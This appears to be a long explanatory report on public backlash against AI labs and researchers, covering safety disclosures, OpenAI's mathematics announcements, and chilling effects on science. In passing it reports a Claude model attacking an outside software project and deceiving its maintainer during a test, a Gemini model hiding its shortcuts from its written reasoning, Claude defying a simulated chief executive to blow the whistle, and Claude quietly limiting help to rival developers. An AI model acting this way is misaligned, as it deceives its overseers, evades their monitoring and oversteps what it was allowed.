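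The reports from October 2026 are harder to dismiss as mild. In a security test that July, a Claude model attacked a real software project outside the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the test, described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But AISI already knew what had happened, so Anthropic could hardly have kept it secret. Yudkowsky hoped for this kind of report, one that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

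Google had more choice about what to disclose. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, also from October 2026, describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model wrote openly about shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company anxious to avoid embarrassment could have left this out, though Google had a reason to publish it, because the accident supported its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The result also resembles Mollick's prediction, since the model learned to stop talking about the behaviour rather than to stop doing it, although a language model is a limited guide to how companies behave.

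Anthropic also had a reason to publish alarming results. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A company with that aim may put up with ridicule that would silence a competitor, so Anthropic's continued publishing is weak evidence about other labs. Nobody outside the labs can count the findings they decided not to publish. The published record refutes the strongest form of the warning, that labs would stop reporting such behaviour, but it can't show whether they report less than they would have without the backlash.

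Whistleblowing still occurs in the tests. In July, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude kept raising the alarm after a simulated version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop, and it coached an employee on how to blow the whistle.

A June 2026 system card set off another dispute, this time over a policy. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its newest Claude models would give less help to people developing rival frontier models (the most advanced kind) without telling them. After what Willison (2026) called "a huge outcry", the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible. This was a much better use of backlash than the attack on Bowman, because critics were objecting to something Anthropic had chosen to do and could change within days. But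 it also gave companies a reason to leave such disclosures out of future system cards.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a six-page card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and promoted its benchmark scores, but published no safety document. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, argued that this broke Google's promises and left the public unable to tell whether Google had tested the model for safety. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that experts feared the industry was backsliding, since OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

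Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, promising a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the card "meager". He suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to hold back the results until the full release. Google denied breaking its commitments.

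| Model | Release in 2025 | First safety document | What it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 22 days later | Six pages, with little on dangerous capabilities |
| GPT-4.1 | April | None planned | OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | Same day | About 120 pages, mostly on safety tests |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | Card dated 42 days later | Tests of refusals, deception and dangerous knowledge |

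By 9 May, Google had added the missing results to the card. The model had not reached any level at which Google would expect severe harm without extra safeguards, but it had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google was planning more frequent tests. Critics thought people should know this before they used the model, but Google disclosed it more than a month after the launch. The card mentioned outside testers for chemical, biological and similar risks but reported only Google's own results.

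The criticism may have hurried the first card, which came out a week after Fortune's article. It is less likely to have prompted the longer technical report in late June, since Google had said all along that it would publish one when the model was generally available. Google and its critics disagreed about what counts as a release. Google regarded the March version as an early preview, but within weeks it was offering the model free to American students.

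In August 2025, sixty British lawmakers criticized Google DeepMind's safety reporting in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to treat public access as deployment, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google had previously refused to confirm whether government agencies took part in testing, but it now told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The letter probably prompted this small disclosure. Time reported that Google had given the institute access only after the model's release in March.

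### Grok 4: no card at all

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. Willison complained at the launch that Grok 4 had no model card. Safety researchers at rival companies soon joined in, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working at OpenAI, wrote that he had hesitated to criticise a competitor but found xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" (quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*). Barak pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek all published model cards, according to Futurism.

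The complaint was easy to check, even though rivals gain when a competitor looks careless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

xAI published the results in its *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% to 71%, depending on the version, against 22% for human experts. The company had therefore added filters to block help with biological weapons. On a test that pressures a model to lie, Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions. The card also reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests it should have refused.

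Marks had asked which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly, and whether the results showed that more safeguards were needed. The card answers the first question and part of the third. But the results are for the versions available in August, and xAI did not say when it had added the filters, so the card does not show how safe Grok 4 was when people first used it. Microsoft, which sells access to the model, found in its own tests that Grok 4 was less aligned than other models it offered.

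xAI has kept publishing cards, which suggests a lasting change. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September and reported that the company had tested that model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came in November, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April. For Grok 4.5, also in 2026, xAI described the card's main purpose as detailing the model's strengths and limitations so that people know where it is useful.

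### Promises and laws

Unlike Bowman's critics, critics of the missing cards could quote the companies' own promises. Google had joined commitments at the White House in 2023, and both Google and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to disclose their models' capabilities and risks. These promises had no legal force, and xAI published no safety results for earlier versions of Grok. The promise alone was evidently not enough to make xAI publish, so something else changed that in the summer of 2025, possibly the outcry.

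Public criticism explains xAI's publication of a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025 better than European law does. The EU's AI Act began to require documentation from makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out a way to comply. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security shortly before the deadline, so it may have had to write much of the material anyway, and the card mentions customers in the EU. But models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, and companies that sign the code need only send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, not publish them.

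California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to what the critics wanted. Developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new one. The largest must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law counts making a model available for others to use as deployment, so it would probably cover a preview like Gemini's. Because the law now requires these disclosures, system cards from 2026 are weaker evidence of voluntary openness than those from 2025, when Anthropic had no such duty.

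SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A simulated email to a drug regulator falls far below that threshold, so a company that finds such behaviour can still choose not to disclose it.

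## OpenAI's mathematics announcements, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI faced a similar backlash over its models' successes in mathematics, whereas the outcries over Claude and Gemini concerned the models' faults. Between October 2025 and October 2026, mathematicians objected to four of OpenAI's announcements, so it is possible to see what one laboratory changed each time. They complained mostly about credit, wording and access to the model, and much less about whether the proofs were right.

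### A deleted post about Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

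Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologised. The backlash clearly caused both, and it corrected a false claim without hindering research. Bloom even praised GPT-5's ability to search the literature. Ten months later, OpenAI published solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183, so it could then make a similar claim truthfully.

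### Outside comments and the Leiden Declaration

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians in advance and published their comments. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

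OpenAI may have learned to seek expert endorsement from the embarrassment in October, though any company with such a result would want it. Either way, readers could hear from independent mathematicians that the result was new. Others soon built on it, and OpenAI later listed five papers that did, including one that refutes another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, for the real numbers.

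On 2 June a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). They had started work on it the previous autumn, at a workshop of about 60 people at Leiden University, so the unit-distance result did not prompt it. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, they want researchers to disclose their use of AI, everyone to credit earlier work, and governments to regulate the industry and fund independent research. Jim Portegies, who led the project, complained that companies keep key details private. Google DeepMind had taken more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, which solved competition problems in 2024.

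The International Mathematical Union, the field's worldwide body, endorsed the declaration, but nobody can enforce it. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians OpenAI had consulted in May, told Gizmodo that much of it "echoes my own thoughts".

### "No progress" for a decade

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's claim that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The accompanying 249-page paper made the same claim, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

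Within days, mathematicians found recent progress in the literature. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said that one proof, about packing balls in high-dimensional space, depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. Miller accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others" and thought it was deliberate.

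Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge had a milder complaint about a result in group theory, the study of algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The result's key step combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he blamed "the big PR machine" for an announcement that ignored them.

Miller complained about a missing citation, and Fournier-Facio about publicity that didn't match the research. Miller's charge of deliberate misconduct is hard to support, because a language model can reproduce an argument without its users knowing where it came from. But that doesn't excuse the omission. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which a computer can check, but someone still has to search the literature for the people who deserve credit.

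OpenAI changed the announcement within a week. In the revised *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The criticism almost certainly caused this reframing. The new wording is accurate, but the page has no note of the change, so someone who read the first version would have no reason to think it was wrong. OpenAI also promised "small updates" to the paper.

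OpenAI quoted no outside mathematicians in its August announcement, dropping the most useful practice it had adopted in May. Willison noticed at once that OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 but did not say how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, at a cost of millions of dollars.

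The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and rushed to solve the bigger problem first with the same method. OpenAI agrees that it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

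The two sides then negotiated privately over credit, with Sébastien Bubeck leading for OpenAI, and their accounts of the talks differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, gives more of Buckmaster's.

| Question | Buckmaster's account | Bubeck's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI try to remove Alpöge? | Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship" | He never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work |
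| What did OpenAI offer? | Lead authorship, computing power and support for the prize, on condition that the paper left out Alpöge | Lead authorship of a rewrite of OpenAI's own proof, which an Anthropic employee should not co-write |
| Was the remark about Buckmaster's career a threat? | Yes | No; it was a poor choice of words about the risk of making false accusations, and he took it back at once |
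| Did the pair's work help OpenAI? | He has no proof, but the method and the timing strongly suggest it | OpenAI saw none of it before they released it |

Despite the anger, both men agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster the lead role on a paper and that Alpöge's employer was an obstacle. They may disagree mainly about which paper they were discussing. If it was the paper on OpenAI's own proof, OpenAI could reasonably hesitate to let a competitor's employee become an author, but the offer still pressured Buckmaster to leave his collaborator behind.

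The best written evidence is Bubeck's first text message to Alpöge, which offered "all the academic accolades" to both mathematicians. It supports Bubeck's claim that he began with good intentions, but it is little help in judging the later calls. Bubeck admits that during those calls he asked why anyone would risk their career over such accusations, and he has apologised for the wording.

### What the pair typed into Codex

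Throughout their project, Buckmaster and Alpöge had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said it had not accessed their data, but wrote that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. Without more evidence, the more cautious statement, that OpenAI cannot rule out an influence, is easier to believe.

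Similar methods alone don't show that OpenAI copied the pair. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach that the AI used. A model could have learned it from their published papers. Buckmaster gave them most of the intellectual credit, but Wallstreetcn noted that OpenAI's statement did not name them. This omission is easier to establish than what happened in the private calls, and the same complaint came up in August.

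Bubeck also argued that OpenAI's team knew too little about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. This is a fair defence against the charge that the team had steered the model with the pair's ideas, but it also means that the people who announced the proof could not have explained it to other experts, as mathematicians normally expect an author to do.

Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, worried that mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas. In a passage that Willison reproduces, he wrote that a mere rumour can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten" a problem. *AI and Mathematical Research*, a position paper dated 15 September by three German mathematicians (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026), proposed two rules that fit the case. Unpublished research should be protected by default, and no one should exploit privileged access to someone else's. Andreas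 Thom had co-written the 2019 paper behind the group theory result.

OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize, but it did not provide the evidence demanded of it. Public logs of the agents' work, and an account of which data the pair's Codex plan allowed OpenAI to use, would do much to settle the matter.

### Two letters and a students' competition

The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, current and former mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) published an open letter against the Mathathon, a two-day competition that students there were organising. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to donate $2 million worth of AI use. Teams in the first round would have 40 hours and $20,000 worth of AI use to work on an unsolved problem.

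Their main argument was that when companies announce that a model has solved something, research mathematicians have to check, explain and sometimes refute the result without pay or credit. They also feared that the sponsors would use talented undergraduates for publicity, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site iFeng.

OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor the next day. Dan Roberts, a research leader at the company, wrote on X that OpenAI recognised how disruptive AI's progress in mathematics was and wanted to talk more with mathematicians. The timing suggests that the letter caused the withdrawal, but OpenAI might have stayed if it had not already been facing criticism over Navier–Stokes.

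The students suffered the consequences of a dispute they had not started. LAist's *Caltech students organized a 'Mathathon' sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes both companies as sponsors before the backlash, and iFeng's report did not make clear how much of the $2 million OpenAI was supplying. The organisers replied that they had not meant to cause such a controversy, and that events like theirs keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics. Their critics had a good point about unpaid checking, but the Mathathon would also have given young mathematicians free use of expensive models, which many in the field want.

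That same week 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that laboratories announce solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also feared that ideas from AI would never become part of mathematics unless people developed them and passed them on.

### Nine advisers and their rules

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred an independent one, and OpenAI agreed. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) started work in late September at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Gowers, who had praised the unit-distance result, and Ulrike Tillmann, a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union.

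People suspected that OpenAI controlled AGMAI. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, replied that members receive no money from the company and can speak publicly about anything except confidential information. AGMAI acknowledges on its website that its influence depends on companies choosing to listen.

The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large batch of new results. It asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, opens with a request that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on private models, then sets out what they should do if they continue. Capucci (2026), a mathematician writing on Mastodon, approved of putting the request first and agreed with the group that equal access to the best models would help mathematics more.

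AGMAI wants the usual preprint, peer review and talks for any new proof that a mathematician fully understands. Its new rules cover proofs that nobody yet understands. OpenAI's next release came a week later.

### The rules against the release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares that advice with what OpenAI did.

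| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased model and said it was important to continue | No |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | Published papers, but promised better citations and explanations next time | Partly |
| Use a scholarly repository that no laboratory controls, and record changes | Used its own GitHub repository; kept all earlier versions and gave each paper a citation | Partly |
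| Publish the model's name, the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Did not name the model; gave prompts and reasoning for ten results, and an average for computing | Mostly no |
| Check proofs formally where possible | Included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results and promised more | Largely |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 | Largely |
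| Fund human understanding through existing non-profits | Promised workshops and conferences, then money for a foundation | Started |

The model tried 4,000 problems, which answers the question Willison raised in August. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 families, or about 234, as fully solved. That is under 6% of the problems tried, and all 372 make up only 9%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The result is still extraordinary, but readers could not have judged it properly without knowing about the failures.

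OpenAI did worst at disclosing prompts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model*, cites the company's statement that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI could therefore easily have published most of the prompts in one short file. In August it published an account of the model's thinking for all ten results, but in October it published only ten such summaries for 372 families.

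The rule on recording changes proved useful within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. It posted a public notice of the withdrawals, whereas in August it had changed the claim about "a decade" without a note.

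Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate for new mathematics, but they support AGMAI's request for formal proofs, because Lean would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign.

### Who thought it was enough?

AGMAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. The Association for Human Mathematics, another group of mathematicians, was much angrier. It wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao reposted on his blog, that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It accused OpenAI of borrowing AGMAI's legitimacy while ignoring the group's main request.

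The accusation is fair. OpenAI cited the guidelines and followed many of the practical ones, but it rejected the request at the top of the page. AGMAI had also made partial compliance easy, because laboratories could treat its detailed instructions as permission to continue. Publishing only the opening request would probably have been worse, though, because OpenAI would have had less reason to disclose the 4,000 attempts. Alfes and colleagues argued that blanket bans would not stop such work permanently and might push it into more secretive settings.

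It is hard to satisfy both the Fields medallists, who complained of haste, and AGMAI, which wanted laboratories to release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI released its results quickly and left much of the explaining to others.

Access to the model remained the biggest unmet demand. AGMAI warned of "a two-tier system" in which the laboratories get ahead of everyone else. Before the August announcement, OpenAI had offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models, but the offer did not include the model behind the October results. The company said it was working to release that model responsibly. It may have had real safety reasons for the delay, as it claimed to have when it held back GPT-2, but keeping the model private also gave it a lead over others.

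### Money and new partnerships

On 16 October OpenAI pledged $5 million to the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and science. Euronews presented the gift as a response to the criticism in *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). The link is plausible, because AGMAI had asked for money through an established non-profit two and a half weeks earlier. The pledge comes to about $13,400 for each of the 372 families. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the model's computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result, so OpenAI was offering more for understanding a result than it had spent on finding it, but $13,400 would pay a postdoctoral researcher for only a couple of months.

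Some researchers started sorting through the results at once. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed the papers on theoretical computer science and related fields as of 7 October and marked which had Lean proofs. The Caltech letter described this sort of work as unpaid.

Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended lasting partnerships with companies, "guided by the mathematics community", and advised departments to change how they hire and evaluate people. It emphasized students and early-career researchers, who have the most to lose if a model solves the problem they are working on.

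## Who is targeted and who goes quiet

OpenAI answered its critics in public, so anyone can compare its August announcement with its October release, but researchers who drop a project because they fear criticism leave no such record. The simplest way to find them is to ask, as Rutgers University sociologist Joanna Kempner did with American scientists whose work politicians had attacked.

### The scientists on the list

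In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Four of them were for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for work on sex, drug use and HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, found the studies scientifically sound and cancelled none.

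For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the targeted researchers two to three years later, then sent a survey to all 162. Eighty-two completed it.

| Reaction to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Agreed that it had created a "chilling effect" | 71% |
| Felt nervous, fearful or "paranoid" about the political climate | 54% |
| Removed "red flag" words from later grant applications | 51% |
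| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% |
| Redesigned studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 5% (four people) |

Most of those who censored themselves disguised their work and carried on with it. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. NIH staff often recommended this kind of reframing. The 7% changed the research itself. One researcher switched from studying single people from sexual minorities to studying married heterosexual couples. Because the NIH had confirmed that the original studies were sound, the dropped and redesigned projects are evidence of a chilling effect, not deterrence.

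Only about a third of the respondents thought their own chances of getting NIH money had fallen. Kempner argues that the others felt safe because they had censored themselves.

The abstract also reports that the controversy strengthened the commitment of about 10% of the group. In the results, however, that 10% is the share who felt "pride" on learning they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. *How Do Scientists React to Controversy?*, Kempner's slides on the study, quotes one researcher who emailed friends to boast of being on a blacklist. But the researchers who said they were more determined to finish their work also censored themselves.

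Half of the targeted researchers did not answer, and they may have differed from those who did. Three people declined because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic, so the bias could run either way. The share of targeted researchers who dropped a study could be anywhere from about 9% (14 of 162), if none of the 80 who did not answer had done so, to 58%, if all of them had. Respondents were also recalling events from years earlier, and Kempner acknowledges that the study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes.

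Kempner's study is not about AI and predates social media's influence on science. The attackers were members of Congress, who vote on the NIH's budget, whereas a critic on X cannot cut anyone's funding. The study's most useful finding for AI may be that researchers had deleted the words Kempner would have searched for in the NIH's grant database, so she could not use it to check for a fall in sex research. Anyone who counts AI papers on a controversial topic may have the same problem.

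### Self-censorship since 2025

Kempner surveyed only people whom the politicians had singled out, so she could not tell whether their colleagues had also become cautious. A newer survey suggests that caution can spread widely. In The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson describe the answers of 280 scientists at 131 American universities. The scientists belong to a standing survey panel and were not selected for having been attacked.

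Survey respondents reported what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. Over half had reviewed or adjusted keywords in research proposals, and almost half had reframed their topics. More than a third had abandoned plans for research on at least one topic, and 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public.

These shares are as high as Kempner's or higher, but the scientists in the new survey faced a bigger threat. No one on the 2003 list lost a grant, while just over half of the scientists in the new survey said their overall funding had declined. They were reacting to federal policy, including cuts to grants. Welch and Johnson did not ask about online criticism, and they give no separate figures for the computer scientists in their sample.

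Neither survey measures how backlash affects AI researchers. The evidence from AI consists mostly of remarks by people who had just been through a controversy. Kosinski predicted that none of his students would do similar work, and LeCun cited the "vitriol" over Galactica to explain Meta's caution. Both had reason to emphasize the harm the criticism did. Any students who decided against a project because of what happened to Kosinski would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

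### What draws an outcry?

Critics may respond to how visible research is rather than how dangerous it is, targeting work with press coverage, a shocking demo or a well-known person attached to it. If so, researchers with harmless projects could also face backlash. Critics may also prefer to target small institutions, which cannot fight back. Five of the outcries can be usefully compared with similar work that drew no backlash on the same scale.

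| Drew an outcry | Similar work that did not | What made the first stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford "gaydar" classifier, 2017 | Replications in 2018 and 2022 | It came first, and The Economist and The Guardian covered it |
| Harrisburg criminality software, 2020 | Papers from 2022 and 2024 | A press release that promised "no racial bias" |
| PULSE, 2020 | StyleGAN, the face generator inside it | A public demo and the picture of Obama |
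| Galactica, 2022 | ChatGPT | Meta advertised it as a tool for writing science |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 mini | A frank safety report and one badly worded post |

None of the five targets was clearly more dangerous than its counterpart. A replication that works can identify gay people as well as the original can, and StyleGAN was the main source of PULSE's bias. ChatGPT reached far more people than Galactica. Publicity predicts these outcries better than likely harm does. The comparison favors publicity, though, because all five pairs start from a famous outcry, and famous outcries are bound to have had publicity. Critics also have less reason to repeat an objection when a second, similar paper appears.

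The paper by Wen and colleagues on generating faces from voices is an exception. Researchers on Twitter called it transphobic, though it had no striking demo and no newspaper had covered it.

Small institutions do not seem to attract more anger. Harrisburg University is the only obscure institution in the table, which also includes Stanford, Duke, Meta and Anthropic. Size might affect how an institution responds, since Harrisburg distanced itself from its researchers while Stanford defended Kosinski. But the University of Zurich is not small, and it also distanced itself from the Reddit experiment.

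Researchers are easier to target when their names are known, as Kosinski, LeCun and Bowman found, but the Zurich researchers reported death threats even though they stayed anonymous.

Backlash can fall on a research paper even when commercial products already do what the paper only described. Oh and colleagues tested their drawings with Face++, a commercial product that labels people by sex and ethnicity, but the anger about misgendering trans people fell on Wen and colleagues, who had only a rough prototype. Likewise, Gizmodo applied the word "phrenology" to an economics paper about reading personality from LinkedIn photos, while the economists themselves now worry about employers who use such methods to screen applicants.

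Products sometimes face backlash too, as the retreat of IBM, Microsoft and Amazon from face recognition in June 2020 showed. But a paper is easier to attack because it comes with a description of the method, a list of authors and often an email address. A company that sells screening software need not publish any of these. If critics go after what they can see, they penalise openness, which was also the worry in the Opus 4 dispute.

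### Critics as targets: Gebru, Anandkumar and Domingos

People who criticise AI research also face attacks. Timnit Gebru's argument with LeCun over PULSE ended with LeCun asking people to stop attacking her. In December 2020, she left Google after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

That month Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington and author of a popular book on machine learning, objected on Twitter to ethics reviews at the NeurIPS conference. "It's alarming that NeurIPS papers are being rejected based on 'ethics reviews'", he wrote in his first tweet, as quoted by the technology news site GeekWire. He asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias, a fair question about any review that can lead to a paper's rejection. Rumman Chowdhury,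 who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that ethical assessment has rigorous methods and that people like Domingos lacked the skills to judge them.

The argument soon moved away from ethics reviews. Domingos clashed at length with Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and Caltech, who had led a petition to change the conference's name from NIPS. He also tweeted that Gebru had been "creating a toxic environment within Google AI" and that Google had not fired her, and he called activists "deranged". Katherine Heller, the conference's diversity and inclusion chair, told him he was violating its code of conduct.

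That evening the leaders of his old department published a statement objecting to the "Twitter flame war", to the word "deranged" and to his "dismissal of concerns" about technology that harms marginalised groups. They said they had asked him to make clear that he spoke only for himself. Domingos accused them of "cowering before the Twitter mob". One of his former doctoral students publicly disavowed his comments.

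The rebuke had little practical effect on Domingos. He had already retired, and Ed Lazowska, one of the department's leaders, said he was "within his rights to tweet". A younger researcher might still have taken the rebuke as a warning, because it criticised Domingos's opinion as well as his language. Domingos later told GeekWire that an "increasingly far-left orthodoxy" was strangling the field and that people "live in fear". Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute called ethical scrutiny of AI research "absolutely essential" but found it hard to disagree with Domingos about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas.

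Anandkumar, who was on the side that Domingos called a mob, was the one who went quiet. She posted a public apology on her blog and, according to GeekWire, said she had closed her Twitter account to stay safe and to spare the people close to her worry. The apology suggests that criticism of her own conduct also played a part in her leaving.

### The campaign against AI safety advocates, 2026

A much larger fight began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned over what he saw as irresponsible AI development. He announced his resignation on X, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By late September his thread had 173 million views, and the heads of several AI companies had spoken in favour of ways to pace development.

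Allies of the Trump administration, which opposes most regulation of AI, attacked within days. In a series of posts on 14 September, President Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation and climate change (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had already suggested with his podcast co-hosts that the alarm was a "psyop" timed for the election season. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

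Much of the anger was directed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. The Pentagon posted, "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini (2026) explains in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many followers of the movement work on safety at the big AI companies because they fear that AI could destroy humanity. They are also mostly young, white, male, highly educated and left-leaning, which makes them easy to caricature.

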